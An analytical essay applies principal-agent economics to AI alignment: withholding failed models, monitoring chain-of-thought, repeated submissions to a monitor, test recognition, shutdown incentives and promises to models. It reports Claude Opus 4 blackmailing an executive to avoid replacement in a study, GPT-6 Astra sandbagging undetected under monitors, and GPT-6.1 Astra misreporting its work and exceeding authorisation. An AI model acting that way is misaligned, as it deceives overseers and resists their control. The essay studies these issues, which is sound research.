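The threat to withhold a model from release may influence the people who build it more than the model itself. Suppose careful work by the training team raises the chance that a model passes its alignment tests from 0.6 to 0.9. The extra effort is a burden of 1 to the team, and a release is worth 4 to it. If the developer withholds every model that fails, careful work gains the team 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average. That is more than the burden of 1, so the team works carefully.

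Now suppose she can read the motives behind each failure. In four cases out of five the motives look harmless, and she releases the model. A careful team gets its model released with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and a careless one with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Care is now worth only 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 to the team, so it stops taking care. She releases slightly more models than before, but about a third of them have failed a test. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that Crémer's argument can apply inside the developer's own organisation even if the model doesn't respond to incentives.

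The developer is also only one of several principals. LaCroix includes users, regulators and people affected by a system among the principals whose interests can conflict, and argues that, on this account, a system can remain misaligned even when it performs well and is transparent. A developer who learns that a valuable model has a minor fault may excuse it because most of the harm would fall on others. Regulators who expect this could insist on a fixed standard for release, even if deciding case by case would use more information.

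### Reading a model's reasoning without training on it

Developers cannot inspect a model's motives perfectly, but as an imperfect substitute they already read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model says the company monitors everything the model does during internal development and deployment, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published two weeks earlier, in August 2026, listed expanding this monitoring as one of the company's new safeguards.

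Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can make those verdicts less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI therefore recommended in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. By September 2026, OpenAI described keeping this reasoning useful for monitoring as a core research goal. A goal constrains a developer less than a rule would, because the developer can weigh it against other goals whenever a model is late or behaves badly.

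Good intentions may not be enough to keep a model's written reasoning a reliable guide to its motives. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company concluded that developers also need ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on its reasoning.

The decline also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned, and other tests supported this. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of the difference could arise because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

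A developer can protect the reading by promising not to train on it, or by setting up an arm's-length rule that keeps it from the trainers. The promise is easier to arrange and lets the trainers learn from what the monitor finds. But the trainers can break it without anyone outside noticing, and they will be most tempted when a small adjustment would remove the last warning before a release. Under an arm's-length rule, a separate team reads the reasoning and reports only whether the model may be released. As in Crémer's argument, the trainers cannot use the reading because they never see it.

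Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal too much if the trainers may try again as often as they like. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor, and the trainers submit one flawed version after another. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten versions passes is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Although no trainer has seen the monitor's reading, the process has still selected a model that the monitor misjudges. An arm's-length rule therefore needs either a limit on the number of attempts or a second check that the developer keeps in reserve.

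Neither arrangement requires the developer to know less about the model she releases. If she stayed as uninformed as Crémer's principal, she might miss a dangerous motive, so it makes more sense for her to inspect the model and restrict how she uses the results than to forgo inspection.

### Models that recognise a test

Inspection would be worth less if models behaved the same way in tests as in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

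In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. They gave the company's Claude Opus 4 a role in a fictional firm where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

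This is a large difference, but the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, so something else in its reasoning could have led to both the conclusion and the blackmail. Anthropic came closer to testing causation in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that corresponded to recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests. This suggests that the model's good conduct had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

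OpenAI reported a related result for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. When researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. Because the researchers had asked for the evasion, the result shows that the model can do this, not that it tends to. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

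These measurements strengthen the case for inspection. Even the tests of Chen and colleagues fail if some clue appears only in real use, whereas a perfect reading of motives would show what the agent meant to do when it met that clue. The suppression experiment is an early step in this direction, although it changed what the model recognised rather than revealing the model's aims.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

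On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. According to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to access outside tools when this could be unsafe.

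OpenAI withheld this model even though it had an obvious reason to excuse it. The company was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as was its rival Anthropic, which had insisted in August that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

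The decision shows that a developer can carry out a threat even when doing so hurts her. It is weaker evidence against Crémer's argument, because OpenAI's tests revealed bad conduct and nothing in the reports suggests that inspecting the model's motives turned up an excuse for it. A real test of the argument would be a case where a model failed its evaluation but inspection showed that its aims were sound.

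OpenAI also had less to lose because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which it had released on 3 September. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) records in *AI #195* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 by correcting GPT-6.1, the decision was closer to retraining an agent than to dismissing one.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less prone to laziness than before but did not stay sufficiently within its authorisation, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Training for persistence can produce an agent that keeps going when it should have asked, which is the opposite of the problem Aghion and Tirole describe.

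Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It restarted its large run only on 28 August, under new safety requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Such a requirement would work as a commitment because it would set the conditions before anyone knows how valuable the model will be. But OpenAI was still working on a framework for it, and described full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

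### Promises to models about their future

Developers have also begun to make promises to their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about later models, but it did not promise to act on them.

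One of its reasons was that, in some test scenarios, Claude models facing replacement had behaved in misaligned ways to avoid it. A model may have less reason to resist retirement if it believes its developer's promise to store its weights and cares whether they are stored.

Anthropic should still keep this promise if it can inspect its models better. Storing weights is cheap compared with a large developer's revenue, so Anthropic would gain little by breaking its word, and later models may learn from public records whether it did. It would be more tempted to break the promise if perfect inspection showed that a retired model was dangerous, or that the promise did not influence the model's behaviour. So far, Anthropic has gone somewhat beyond what it promised. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in early 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, after the model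 said in its interview that it would like to keep sharing its reflections.

A promise to pay an agent for useful disclosures, or to leave its aims unchanged, would require its developer to give up more, so the agent's lack of evidence matters more. The agent may have read that its developer kept earlier promises, but it cannot easily check whether the developer is telling the truth this time.

### Continued operation as an incentive

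A developer could also make an agent's future depend on its conduct. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes this for personal AI agents that keep an account, a memory and a stream of tasks for months. The agent's record of service would determine how much computing power and authority it gets, and the agent would lose its accumulated standing if the principal reset it. The scheme requires only that the agent take its future allocations into account when it makes choices, and Su doesn't claim that agents have feelings or needs.

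In Su's model, the agent can work at a cost of c_H or shirk at a lower cost of c_L, and it succeeds with probability p_H or p_L. The principal verifies a result with probability s and pays a bonus w for each verified success. If she finds a failure, she never pays a bonus again. Su's theorem says that the agent works if its discount factor is at least

δ* = [(c_H − c_L) − ws(p_H − p_L)] / (wsp_L − c_L)

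or zero if this is negative. The top of the fraction is what the agent gains now by shirking, and the bottom is its payoff from shirking for one period. More checking lowers the threshold, so Su concludes that "persistence substitutes for monitoring". A principal who can verify little may still get good work from an agent that expects a long future with her.

Su's proof treats shirking as always ending the bonuses and working as never ending them. But the principal sees only verified results, and an agent sometimes works and fails, or shirks and succeeds. The table compares the theorem with a calculation that allows for this. The bonus is 10, working costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time, and shirking costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time.

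| Share of results verified | Discount factor needed by Su's formula | Discount factor needed if only a verified failure ends the bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | No value is high enough |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

A long future can still replace some monitoring, but much less than the theorem implies, because an agent that is rarely checked is unlikely to lose its bonuses by shirking, however much it values them.

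Better inspection could also weaken this incentive. Su assumes that the principal carries out the punishment. But a principal who could read the agent's motives and saw that a failure was bad luck or a passing lapse would want to restore the agent's standing. Resetting the agent would also destroy the memory and experience that make it useful to her. An agent that has served longer has more to lose from a reset, but the principal would lose more too, which makes her threat less credible.

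The evidence that current models respond to such incentives is weak. In an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success over 240 runs. A policy that changed the resources the agents received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That may show only that more computing power helps, since the agents didn't have to earn it by working harder. In a separate simulation, Su's full scheme reduced the share of false claims of success from 33% to 11.5%, but the agents' responses to incentives are built into that simulator.

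If models don't respond to a developer's promises or threats, inspecting them does little to weaken their incentives. If she builds agents that do respond, as Su suggests, she can threaten to shut them down, but an agent that values its continued operation also has a reason to resist shutdown. Su acknowledges that such a scheme must limit incentives for self-preservation. A developer who could read motives perfectly might prefer an agent indifferent to its own future, since she could check its aims directly and wouldn't need the threat.
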